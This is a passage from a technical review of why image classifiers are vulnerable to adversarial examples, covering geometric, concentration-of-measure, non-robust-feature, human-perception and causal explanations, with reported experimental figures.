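| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

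As the theorems predict, the contrast is largest for ImageNet, which has by far the most inputs per image. But the figures for the smaller images are higher than flat boundaries would produce. On CIFAR-10, a random perturbation ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary would cross it only if its component toward the boundary were at least about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 2,000 attempts per image, that would happen for about 3 images in 100,000, but the networks failed on 40.6% of images. Either their boundaries curve toward the data at these distances, or the attack often missed the closest error.

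These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, because the two groups used noise of different sizes. Ford and colleagues increased the noise until errors appeared, whereas Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. With a flat boundary, noise has to be about 24 times that length on CIFAR-10 before 1% of samples are misclassified, and about 167 times for a photograph with 150,528 values.

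A small but definite gap between the data and the decision boundary makes a classifier look stable in random tests, even though it remains easy to attack. Sutton and colleagues also built a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to zero as dimensions are added. In that case, random noise changes the label with a probability that stays above a fixed level.

The two groups differ more on training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness. In Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it did little for robustness and greatly reduced accuracy. The groups used different networks and attacks, so their results don't establish how much noise training can achieve.

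### Concentration of measure

A stronger claim is that adversarial examples would exist near most inputs whatever the shape of the decision boundary. The arguments for it rest on concentration of measure. On a high-dimensional sphere, for example, almost all of the surface lies close to any given equator. A cap that covers just 1% of the surface must therefore reach nearly to the equator and come close to most other points.

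Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset to suit this argument. Its two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack restricted to the surface of the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

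They proved that if a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shape of a given size has the least area close to it. A cap is farther from the other points than any other error region of equal area, so scattering a model's errors brings them closer to those points. In 500 dimensions, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the distance.

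Given the theorem, explaining why there are errors near most points reduces to explaining why there are any errors at all. The theorem does not constrain perfect classifiers, which exist for this dataset. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a classifier that is near-perfect even under attack. Gilmer and colleagues' simplest network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid, also reached a perfect solution with unlimited training data. With a million examples, it got 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes wrong, but they estimated its error rate at only about 10⁻²⁰ because the effects of the wrong axes cancelled out on typical points. When they started the same network from a perfect solution and continued training, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

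Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the need for an error rate. They considered images with n pixels between 0 and 1, which together form a cube, and any classifier that gives every point in the cube a label. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half the cube, and let U be the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has a differently labelled point within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

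1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the class spreads evenly over the cube, U = 1, and ε = 1 gives a probability of 99.97%. A change of length 1 is tiny compared with the diagonal of the cube, which is 388 in 150,528 dimensions.

The guarantee depends on U, the class's maximum density. If the class instead fills a cube half as wide in every direction, U is 2 to the power 150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, a third of the whole cube's diagonal. Natural images are much more concentrated than that, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. If they lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, the density is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply directly. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to give the surface some thickness, but the result then applies to the noisy images.

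The theorem also defines an adversarial example differently from usual. It covers any way of labelling the cube, including the labels a person would give, so a nearby point with a different label need not be misclassified. The theorem is weak for the max norm, which most attacks on images use.

Like Tanay and Griffin, Shafahi and colleagues argue that dimension alone isn't the cause, but their result covers every possible classifier. If each MNIST pixel becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the Euclidean length of the image and the Euclidean size of the perturbation that fools every possible classifier both grow by exactly a factor of b. Their adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely. Networks with ordinary training became more fragile on larger images, and Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the training. They also found that CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable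 than networks for enlarged MNIST digits, with or without adversarial training, although the images were similar in size (3,072 values and 3,136 pixels). They attributed this difference to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues gave direct evidence that their own bound does not carry over to images. They constructed a flat-edged region that contains 1% of MNIST digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the region is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A 1% error rate on MNIST therefore does not require errors to be so close. The construction works because MNIST images vary a lot in about 100 directions and very little in the rest, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all directions.

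For Gaussian noise around a given image, however, the assumptions hold by construction. Ford and colleagues used a version of the isoperimetric inequality to show that, for any classifier, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate on noisy copies. Five networks came close to this limit. The limit applies only to the noisy copies, so the clean image may be farther from an error. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations of clean digits better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

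*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies this kind of argument to networks with random weights. Like Daniely and Mehalel's result, it does not cover trained networks.

### The dimpled manifold

Another account starts from the low-dimensional surface that weakens the concentration theorems. Researchers call this surface the image manifold. It is the set of realistic images, and moving along it changes things like pose, lighting and shape. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training leaves the decision boundary lying almost flat against this surface.

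We can picture the manifold as a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered over it. Shamir and colleagues argue that training first pulls the boundary down onto the sheet, which they call clinging, and then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. This is easier than building the vertical walls one might expect between the groups, because the network can use the vertical direction, in which the data don't vary, to make small bends have large effects on its score. The network classifies everything above the boundary as cat and everything below it as guacamole, although almost none of it looks like either.

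An attacker only has to move a cat picture a tiny distance down to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the direction of the guacamole pictures. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which requires sharper bends in the boundary. These bends make training harder and may lower accuracy on clean images.

The model also offers an explanation for why networks trained on perturbed, wrongly labelled images can classify ordinary ones. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and labels it guacamole, and moves each guacamole up by 2ε and labels it cat. If a second network is trained on the moved pictures and its boundary runs ε above those labelled guacamole and ε below those labelled cat, that boundary again passes ε below the original cats and ε above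 the original guacamole, so the second network labels the originals correctly.

Shamir and colleagues could observe clinging and dimpling directly only in artificial data with two or three dimensions. On CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50. This distance dropped during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, as their model predicts. But it was already quite small before training began. In high dimensions, then, a random network's boundary is already near the images, so clinging can explain only part of its closeness.

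For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They then split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was much larger and was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the manifold barely affected the scores, but when amplified it changed the images in ways that made visual sense. For example, it opened the loops of an 8 to form a 2, and turned the grass beneath an aeroplane blue, like the sea under a ship.

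Even a random vector would have 90% to 99% of its squared length perpendicular to the autoencoder's surface, because the surface has 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the image space. The fact that most of a perturbation is perpendicular therefore isn't strong evidence on its own. Restricting the attack is a better test. Attacks confined to perpendicular directions needed only slightly larger perturbations than unrestricted ones, while attacks confined to the surface needed much larger ones, so the network is much less sensitive to realistic changes in the picture than to unrealistic ones.

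### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold itself, so the dimpled manifold model can't explain them all. Stutz and colleagues looked for such examples using a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them, so a few numbers describe each possible image. Ordinary PGD moved images off this manifold almost at right angles. When they searched the manifold for the point closest to each of the resulting adversarial examples, they nearly always found the original image.

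They then perturbed the numbers that describe the image instead of perturbing its pixels. This produced slightly rotated or sheared letters that were still clearly recognizable as the same letter but were misclassified. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they learned an approximate manifold for each class and perturbed images along it, which produced changes such as an 8 without its tail. These on-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and the approximate manifolds sometimes produced malformed images.

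Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors, since they are realistic images that could have appeared in a test set. Training on them improved test accuracy. The researchers therefore distinguish these adversarial examples, which more data helps with, from the off-manifold ones that ordinary attacks exploit.

The concentric spheres seem to contradict this division, because their errors lie on the manifold and yet very close to most points. But their manifold has far more dimensions than the one Stutz and colleagues studied. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface with only one direction perpendicular to it, so nearly all possible perturbations run along it. Stutz and colleagues described each handwritten character with ten numbers. Concentration of measure has little effect in ten dimensions, and the data hardly vary in the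 hundreds of remaining pixel directions.

Transfer is harder for these geometric accounts to explain. Shamir and colleagues list it as their main open problem and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will help. A shared manifold could explain why the boundaries of two networks both pass close to the same photograph, but not why a step that crosses one boundary should cross the other. The networks could differ in which of the thousands of directions perpendicular to the manifold they use, and in which side they label "cat". Something in the training data would have to make separately trained networks use similar directions and put "cat" on the same side.

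## From 2019: predictive features that small changes can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that separately trained networks share weaknesses because they learn the same patterns from the data. Some of these patterns reliably predict the label on ordinary new images but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them, making them indicate the wrong label.

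### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Writing E for an average over the data, they distinguish three kinds:

- A *useful* feature correlates with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- A *robustly useful* feature still does so when the attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
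- A *useful, non-robust* feature meets the first condition, but its worst-case correlation is below zero.

Fawzi and colleagues' line images are a simple example, since every pixel is brighter by a in one class and darker by a in the other. Let f be the average brightness, measured from the midpoint between the classes and divided by a. Then y · f(x) = 1 for every image, the highest correlation possible. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the correlation can fall to 1 − ε/a. With ε = a/2 it is still 0.5, so the feature is robust. With ε = 2a it is −1, and the feature indicates the wrong class for every image. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on ε, and the definitions don't refer to human vision.

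Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the consequences for two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the inputs vary independently, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose input a has a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1, while input b has a mean of ±0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier using only a is right 84% of the time, and one using only b is right 98% of the time. The best classifier using both weights b 2,000 times as heavily as a and is right 98.7% of the time, but moving b by slightly more than 0.0025 changes its answer for a typical point. The geometry resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, but here b carries real information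 about the class, so more training data would not remove the tilt.

Adversarial training with a small Euclidean budget has the effect of replacing each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ shrinks to zero as the budget does. If 1/λ is 0.01, the weight on b drops from 2,000 to about 0.2 and the weight on a barely changes. The classifier now resists small changes to b, but its accuracy falls to about 84%. This would explain why adversarial training costs accuracy on clean images. The cost isn't universal, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

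### Training on images without non-robust features

If non-robust features make networks fragile, removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Nobody can edit such features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps, until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it much as it did to x.
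3. They gave the adjusted picture the label of x.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary images.

Because the starting picture was random, anything in it that the robust network ignored was uninformative about the label. The control experiment repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, with perturbation budgets measured in the Euclidean norm.

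| Training method and images | Clean | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust network's images produced a partly robust classifier, so ordinary training doesn't always produce fragile networks. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the classifier's accuracy by no more than two points. But at the larger perturbation budget, its accuracy was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's. It lost some robustness on new filtered images and more on ordinary images. The filter itself came from adversarial training, so the experiment shows that robustness can be transferred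 through a dataset, but doesn't show that one can obtain it from data without adversarial training.

### Learning from wrongly labelled images

In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse and tried to leave only non-robust features to learn from. For each training image, they chose a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to find a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class. Then they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

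"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested two ways of choosing the target class. One picked it at random, and the other always used the next class in the list, so every bird was relabelled "cat" and every cat "deer". The paper tested both on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad animal classes, with a limit of 3.

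| Training images | CIFAR-10, clean test | Restricted ImageNet, clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Almost every training label in these sets looks wrong to a person. In the next-class version, the visible evidence is misleading, because a network that learned what cats look like from it would call a clean photograph of a cat a "deer". The CIFAR-10 network gave this shifted answer for only 16.2% of test images and the correct one for 43.7%. Only the perturbations consistently linked the pictures to the correct classes. The patterns that an attack added to pictures of birds to make a network answer "cat" must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats.

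When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of clean images and the shifted label for 65.5%. One would expect this if the robust network had few non-robust features for the attack to exploit.

The same idea explains why perturbations transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same faint "cat" pattern, a perturbation that adds it will push both toward "cat". Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-class images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. Perturbations made for a ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from those images. Five architectures is a small sample, but the prediction was more specific than those the geometric accounts had offered.

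### Leakage and copying

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether a network could instead learn from such images because the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can change it by 0.1. With random targets, a cat picture ends up at 1.1 if its new label is "cat" and at 0.9 if it is "dog". The feature had no correlation with the new labels before the attack, but it has a small one afterwards, which a network could learn from.

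Goh trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 using only ten provably robust features. Training on the random-target images gave 23.5% accuracy on the clean test set, where guessing gives 10%, so leakage could explain some of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Goh considers this a weak lower bound on leakage. Training on the next-class images gave 6.8%, which is below chance, as expected if the visible features were associated with the wrong class. The accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues reported for the next-class images is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is lower.

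Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one, which is called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, those features must help with ordinary photographs, or the new network would do badly on the test set.

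That reply is persuasive against simple copying, but it doesn't rule out Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model, in which the perturbations need not contain any pattern found in real images. The retraining experiment alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the transfer of adversarial examples between models favours shared features, because the dimpled manifold model doesn't explain it.

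### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that exploit the errors of a single network. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss of the attacked network f for the target label t. Nakkiran added a second term and minimised

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where x′ is the perturbed image, y is its correct label and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same data. The attack therefore looks for a perturbation that makes f answer t while the other ten still answer y. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10 with these perturbations.

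| Attack | Success on attacked network | Success on a new network | Retrained network: correct label | Retrained network: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Max norm 8/255, single-network | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean 2.5, single-network | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

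The single-network perturbations fooled their target network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new network, even one outside the group of ten. A network retrained on the perturbed images learned to give the visible objects their shifted labels and learned almost nothing else. Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature therefore exist near the same images as ordinary adversarial examples.

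Engstrom and colleagues accept this result and say they never meant to claim that useful features cause every adversarial example. They add that it strengthens the link between features and transfer, since a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer. Their reply seems right, and it narrows the theory. Non-robust features can explain the perturbations that standard attacks find and why many of them transfer, but not why networks are vulnerable to attacks designed to avoid those features.

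The PGD rows also complicate the original result. Engstrom and colleagues point out that their retrained network followed the non-robust features more than the visible ones (43.7% to 16.2%). With Nakkiran's max-norm perturbations, the network followed the visible features more (40.4% to 23.7%). Which kind of feature dominates evidently depends on the attack and the training setup.

Adversarial examples may also have sources other than useful patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis propose interference between features that share neurons, and Nakkiran built a case in which overfitting is enough. Each image in his dataset is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the images have wrong labels. A simple linear rule withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted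 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel could then reverse its classification of almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile as it bent its boundary around the wrong labels, much like Tanay and Griffin's support vector machine when it fitted pictures of pure noise.

Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. It allows any function, so for every robust feature there is another that agrees with it on all real images and takes the opposite value on points very close to them. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features, including the black and white squares. Engstrom and colleagues, responding to a related construction by Goh, concede that their definitions are looser than they would like, but argue that their experiments support a stronger claim. If a non-robust feature were only a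 useful robust feature plus a useless fragile one, the attack would reverse the useless part, and a network trained on the next-class images would fail on clean ones.

### Other ways of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

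They built robust and non-robust image sets by the filtering method, trained a network on each set with each of the four methods, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation. They measured usefulness as the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original images. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.791 with the robust images, the lowest of the four methods, and 0.433 with the non-robust images. The lowest score with the non-robust images was 0.307. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model.

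The result was similar when Li and colleagues made non-robust CIFAR-10 images with a contrastive network. Contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy on them, while supervised training reached 18.7%, the diffusion model 13.7%, and masked image modelling 10.1%, no better than guessing. Adversarial examples likewise transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same, but they transferred well between different supervised architectures.

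The measurements support a weaker conclusion than that of Li and colleagues, who hold that non-robust features are shortcuts that belong to a training method, and not "real" features. Representing a pattern too faint to affect the picture does little to help a network fill in missing patches, so a network's failure to represent the pattern when trained on that task doesn't show that the pattern can't predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful feature requires only that it correlate with the label. The results do count against the idea that any learner would find these features in the data. Two networks share them when they are trained on similar images with similar goals, so an explanation of transfer has to include both.

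Li and colleagues also retested the robust images with AutoAttack. A network with ordinary supervised training on them kept 18.9% accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. It kept 12.4% at a max-norm budget of 4/255, a harder test because it allows Euclidean changes of up to 0.87. Under the max-norm attack, the worst of the four training methods gave only 0.23% accuracy on a similar set of images. Flipping, cropping and recolouring the images during supervised training raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 8.2% to 20.8%. Filtering the data gives some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does, and the amount depends on how the network is trained.

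### What people can detect

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans. Three sets of experiments bear on this, and they use very different perturbations.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments in which 1,800 people chose labels for images that had fooled a network. In most cases, participants were asked to guess the network's answer. The first experiment used 48 synthetic patterns that AlexNet had misclassified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time (chance was 50%), and 98% of participants did better than chance. When people chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance.

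People also did better than chance with altered photographs and digits. For 100 handwritten digits that a network had misread after an attack, 89% of participants beat chance at guessing the network's wrong answer, and agreement with the network was above chance for 73% of the digits. But these attacks changed up to 14% of the pixels, often conspicuously. Another set of images had a visible patch of noise in one corner, which sometimes looked like a small picture of the target class. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the network's answer when faint perturbations were spread over a whole photograph. Their results show that people can often make sense of visible attacks, but provide little evidence about the small perturbations used to define non-robust features.

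Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested those smaller budgets. Their first experiment still used a large one, 32 brightness steps. In it, 38 people saw a photograph very briefly and chose between its true class and the class that the attack aimed at. They made more errors than when the same perturbation was upside down. The difference was between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), with a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.66. The perturbation may have caused part of this difference by hiding important details.

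Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, had no time limit and used budgets of 2 to 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People chose the version predicted from the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The bias grew with the budget but was detectable even at two steps, where Cohen's d was 0.18 to 0.20. In the experiment with two rival target classes, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time at two steps. A network that Veerabadran and colleagues had not used to make the perturbations selected it 85.3% of the time.

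So people are sensitive to these patterns, but only very slightly. Veerabadran and colleagues also made each perturbation to fool several networks at once, which should favour patterns that many networks share over patterns specific to one. In a further experiment, people clearly preferred perturbations from a network based on self-attention, which compares distant parts of an image directly, to those from a convolutional network (d = 0.91). The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, so people may have been responding partly to changes in shape.

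Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked at the perturbations separately from the images. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, they made ten slightly noisy copies, computed a perturbation for each copy on each of 270 networks, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. Averaging largely cancelled the noise that differed between networks. After rescaling for display, the average often showed the outline of the original object, such as a shark, with its light and dark areas reversed.

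Twelve people looked at each averaged perturbation and named the class of the original photograph from the list of 20. They were right 80.7% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. VGG-16, which was not used to make the perturbations, classified 56.0% of them correctly, but only 5.5% of perturbations made from a single network. Averaging also made the attack stronger. When every pixel was changed by 0.02, averaged perturbations reduced the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while single-network perturbations reduced it to 63.3%.

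These attacks aimed only to make the networks wrong, and people recognised the object being suppressed. Such a perturbation lowers the contrast of features that people also use. Menn and colleagues found that the part of the perturbation on the object reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while the part on the background left it between 60.6% and 69.0%. This suggests that ordinary attacks mix faint robust features with non-robust ones, as Goh had found by other means. It doesn't prove that the visible outline reduced accuracy, because imperceptible patterns may also be concentrated on the object.

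Together, the experiments rule out a sharp division between features that people can detect and features that only networks can. Networks still rely on faint patterns much more than people do, and the reason is unsettled. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the visual acuity or cognitive ability to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. Veerabadran and colleagues read the theory of Ilyas and colleagues as saying that networks exploit features that are "predictive but not causal", so a confounder could explain the correlation between those features and the labels.

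## From 2020: spurious correlation as the cause

A confounder is a factor that influences both the image and the label, creating a non-causal correlation between them. For example, people often photograph dogs outdoors, so a network trained on those photographs may use the grass to recognise dogs. From 2020, several groups proposed that adversarial perturbations work by changing such spuriously correlated patterns, and that a network would resist the perturbations if it learned only causal patterns.

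Cheng Zhang, Kun Zhang and Yingzhen Li built an early model of this kind, CAMA, in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020). A NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020), apparently writing about the same paper, called the causal part "somewhat decorative" and added that all the causal notions could be removed, because in so simple a model the do-calculus is no different from ordinary conditional probability. Later causal defences could be checked for the same weakness by removing the causal part and measuring how much robustness remains.

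### Content and style

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, drew a causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. They divided everything that shapes a natural image into content, which determines the label, and style, which doesn't:

content → label

content → image ← style

Content and style are independent. The attacker's perturbation depends on the image, the label and the network's weights. Setting the perturbation to zero, written do(perturbation = 0), gives the ordinary images, and setting it to the output of an attack gives the adversarial ones.

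In this graph, style alone carries no information about the label. But once the image is fixed, the two become linked, because whatever part of the image style doesn't explain must come from content. Suppose content c and style s are each +1 or −1, and c is also the label. One pixel has the value c + s and another has the value 0.01s. If the first pixel is 0, c and s must be opposites, so learning the style reveals the label. A classifier can compute the first pixel minus 100 times the second, which always equals c. It classifies every unaltered image correctly, but changing the second pixel by slightly more than 0.01 can reverse its answer.

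Zhang, Gong and colleagues split the prediction in a similar way:

P(label | image) = Σₛ P(s | image) · P(label | image, s)

They argue that a perturbation too small to see can't change the style much, so it must act through the second factor. They conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely too much on spurious correlations between style and label.

The two-pixel example shows that this mechanism is possible, but "spurious" is a misleading name for it. The classifier needs the style to subtract it, and without the second pixel it could not determine the label whenever the first was 0. Zhang, Gong and colleagues also say that a network could do well by fitting the link between style and label while ignoring content, and they cite Ilyas and colleagues' training on wrongly labelled images in support. This claim contradicts their own graph, in which style is independent of the label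 unless content is also taken into account.

Their defence, CausalAdv, adds a term to adversarial training. A second classifier learns to predict the correct label from the network's representation of style, on both clean and perturbed images. The aim is to make the relation between style and label the same for both kinds of image, not to remove it. Without this term, one version reduces to Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and the other to TRADES, a popular variant. For a wide CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack, the term raised accuracy from 49.58% to 51.56% in the first version and from 52.46% to 54.09% in the second, so nearly all of the robustness comes from adversarial training.

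### The attack as a confounding effect

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, assumed a different graph, in which an unobserved confounder C influences both the image X and the label Y:

X ← C → Y

X → Y

Tang and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier that counts vertical edges because these accompany the digit 1. An attacker can add a few edges more easily than redraw the whole digit. They suggest that non-robust features are confounding effects of this kind, carried by details such as local textures, small edges and faint shadows.

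They define the confounding effect as the difference between P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)). An attacker seeks the perturbation δ that maximises the probability of a wrong label ŷ, P(Y = ŷ | X = x + δ). Tang and colleagues assume that an allowed perturbation never changes the object's structure, so P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ)) is the same for every δ. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect which δ is best, so the attacker might as well maximise

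P(Y = ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ))

which is the confounding effect.

This derivation doesn't show that a confounder exists. It holds the causal term fixed, so it treats any error from a small perturbation as a confounding effect, whatever the error's origin. It would also apply to the network that Nakkiran trained on black and white squares, even though that network became fragile by fitting random label errors and no confounder was involved. The derivation also uses P(Y | X) in two senses. In the graph, it describes a correlation in the data, but in an attack, it describes the output of a trained network. The two can differ, especially for images unlike those in the training set.

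### Masks as an instrumental variable

Since nobody can observe these confounders directly, Tang and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a quantity R that influences the image, is independent of the confounders, and affects the label only through the image. They call their method causal intervention by instrumental variable, or CiiV.

A small linear example shows how an instrument helps. Suppose y = 2x + 3c and x = c + r, where c is the hidden confounder and r is the instrument. With r = 0, an increase in c from 0 to 1 raises x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 5, so x seems to have an effect of 5. If c instead stays at 1 while r increases from 0 to 1, x rises from 1 to 2 and y from 5 to 7, which gives the true effect of 2.

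In CiiV, the instrument is a mask that imitates the retina, which has more light receptors at its centre than at its edges. Each mask always keeps the pixels at a chosen point and randomly drops a larger share of pixels further away. Tang and colleagues used a three-by-three grid of such points. They also varied the exposure at random, by up to 0.9 in either direction, and averaged three versions of each masked image.

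Let αᵣ be the share of the image that mask r leaves visible. Tang and colleagues assume that the causal effect grows in proportion to αᵣ, because an object becomes easier to recognise as more of its outline comes into view. They assume that the confounding effect doesn't grow this way. The network's output for the masked image xᵣ is then

Y(xᵣ) ≈ αᵣ · D + k

where D is the causal effect of the whole image and k is the confounding effect. For each pair of masks i and j, they add a loss

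|αⱼ · Y(xᵢ) − αᵢ · Y(xⱼ)|

Substituting the first formula into the second cancels D and leaves |αⱼ − αᵢ| · |k|. If D = 8, k = 2, and the masks leave 50% and 25% of the image visible, the outputs are 6 and 4 and the loss is |0.25 × 6 − 0.5 × 4| = 0.5. Without the confounding effect (k = 0), the outputs would be 4 and 2 and the loss zero. In practice, Tang and colleagues apply this loss to the network's internal features and add it to the usual cross-entropy.

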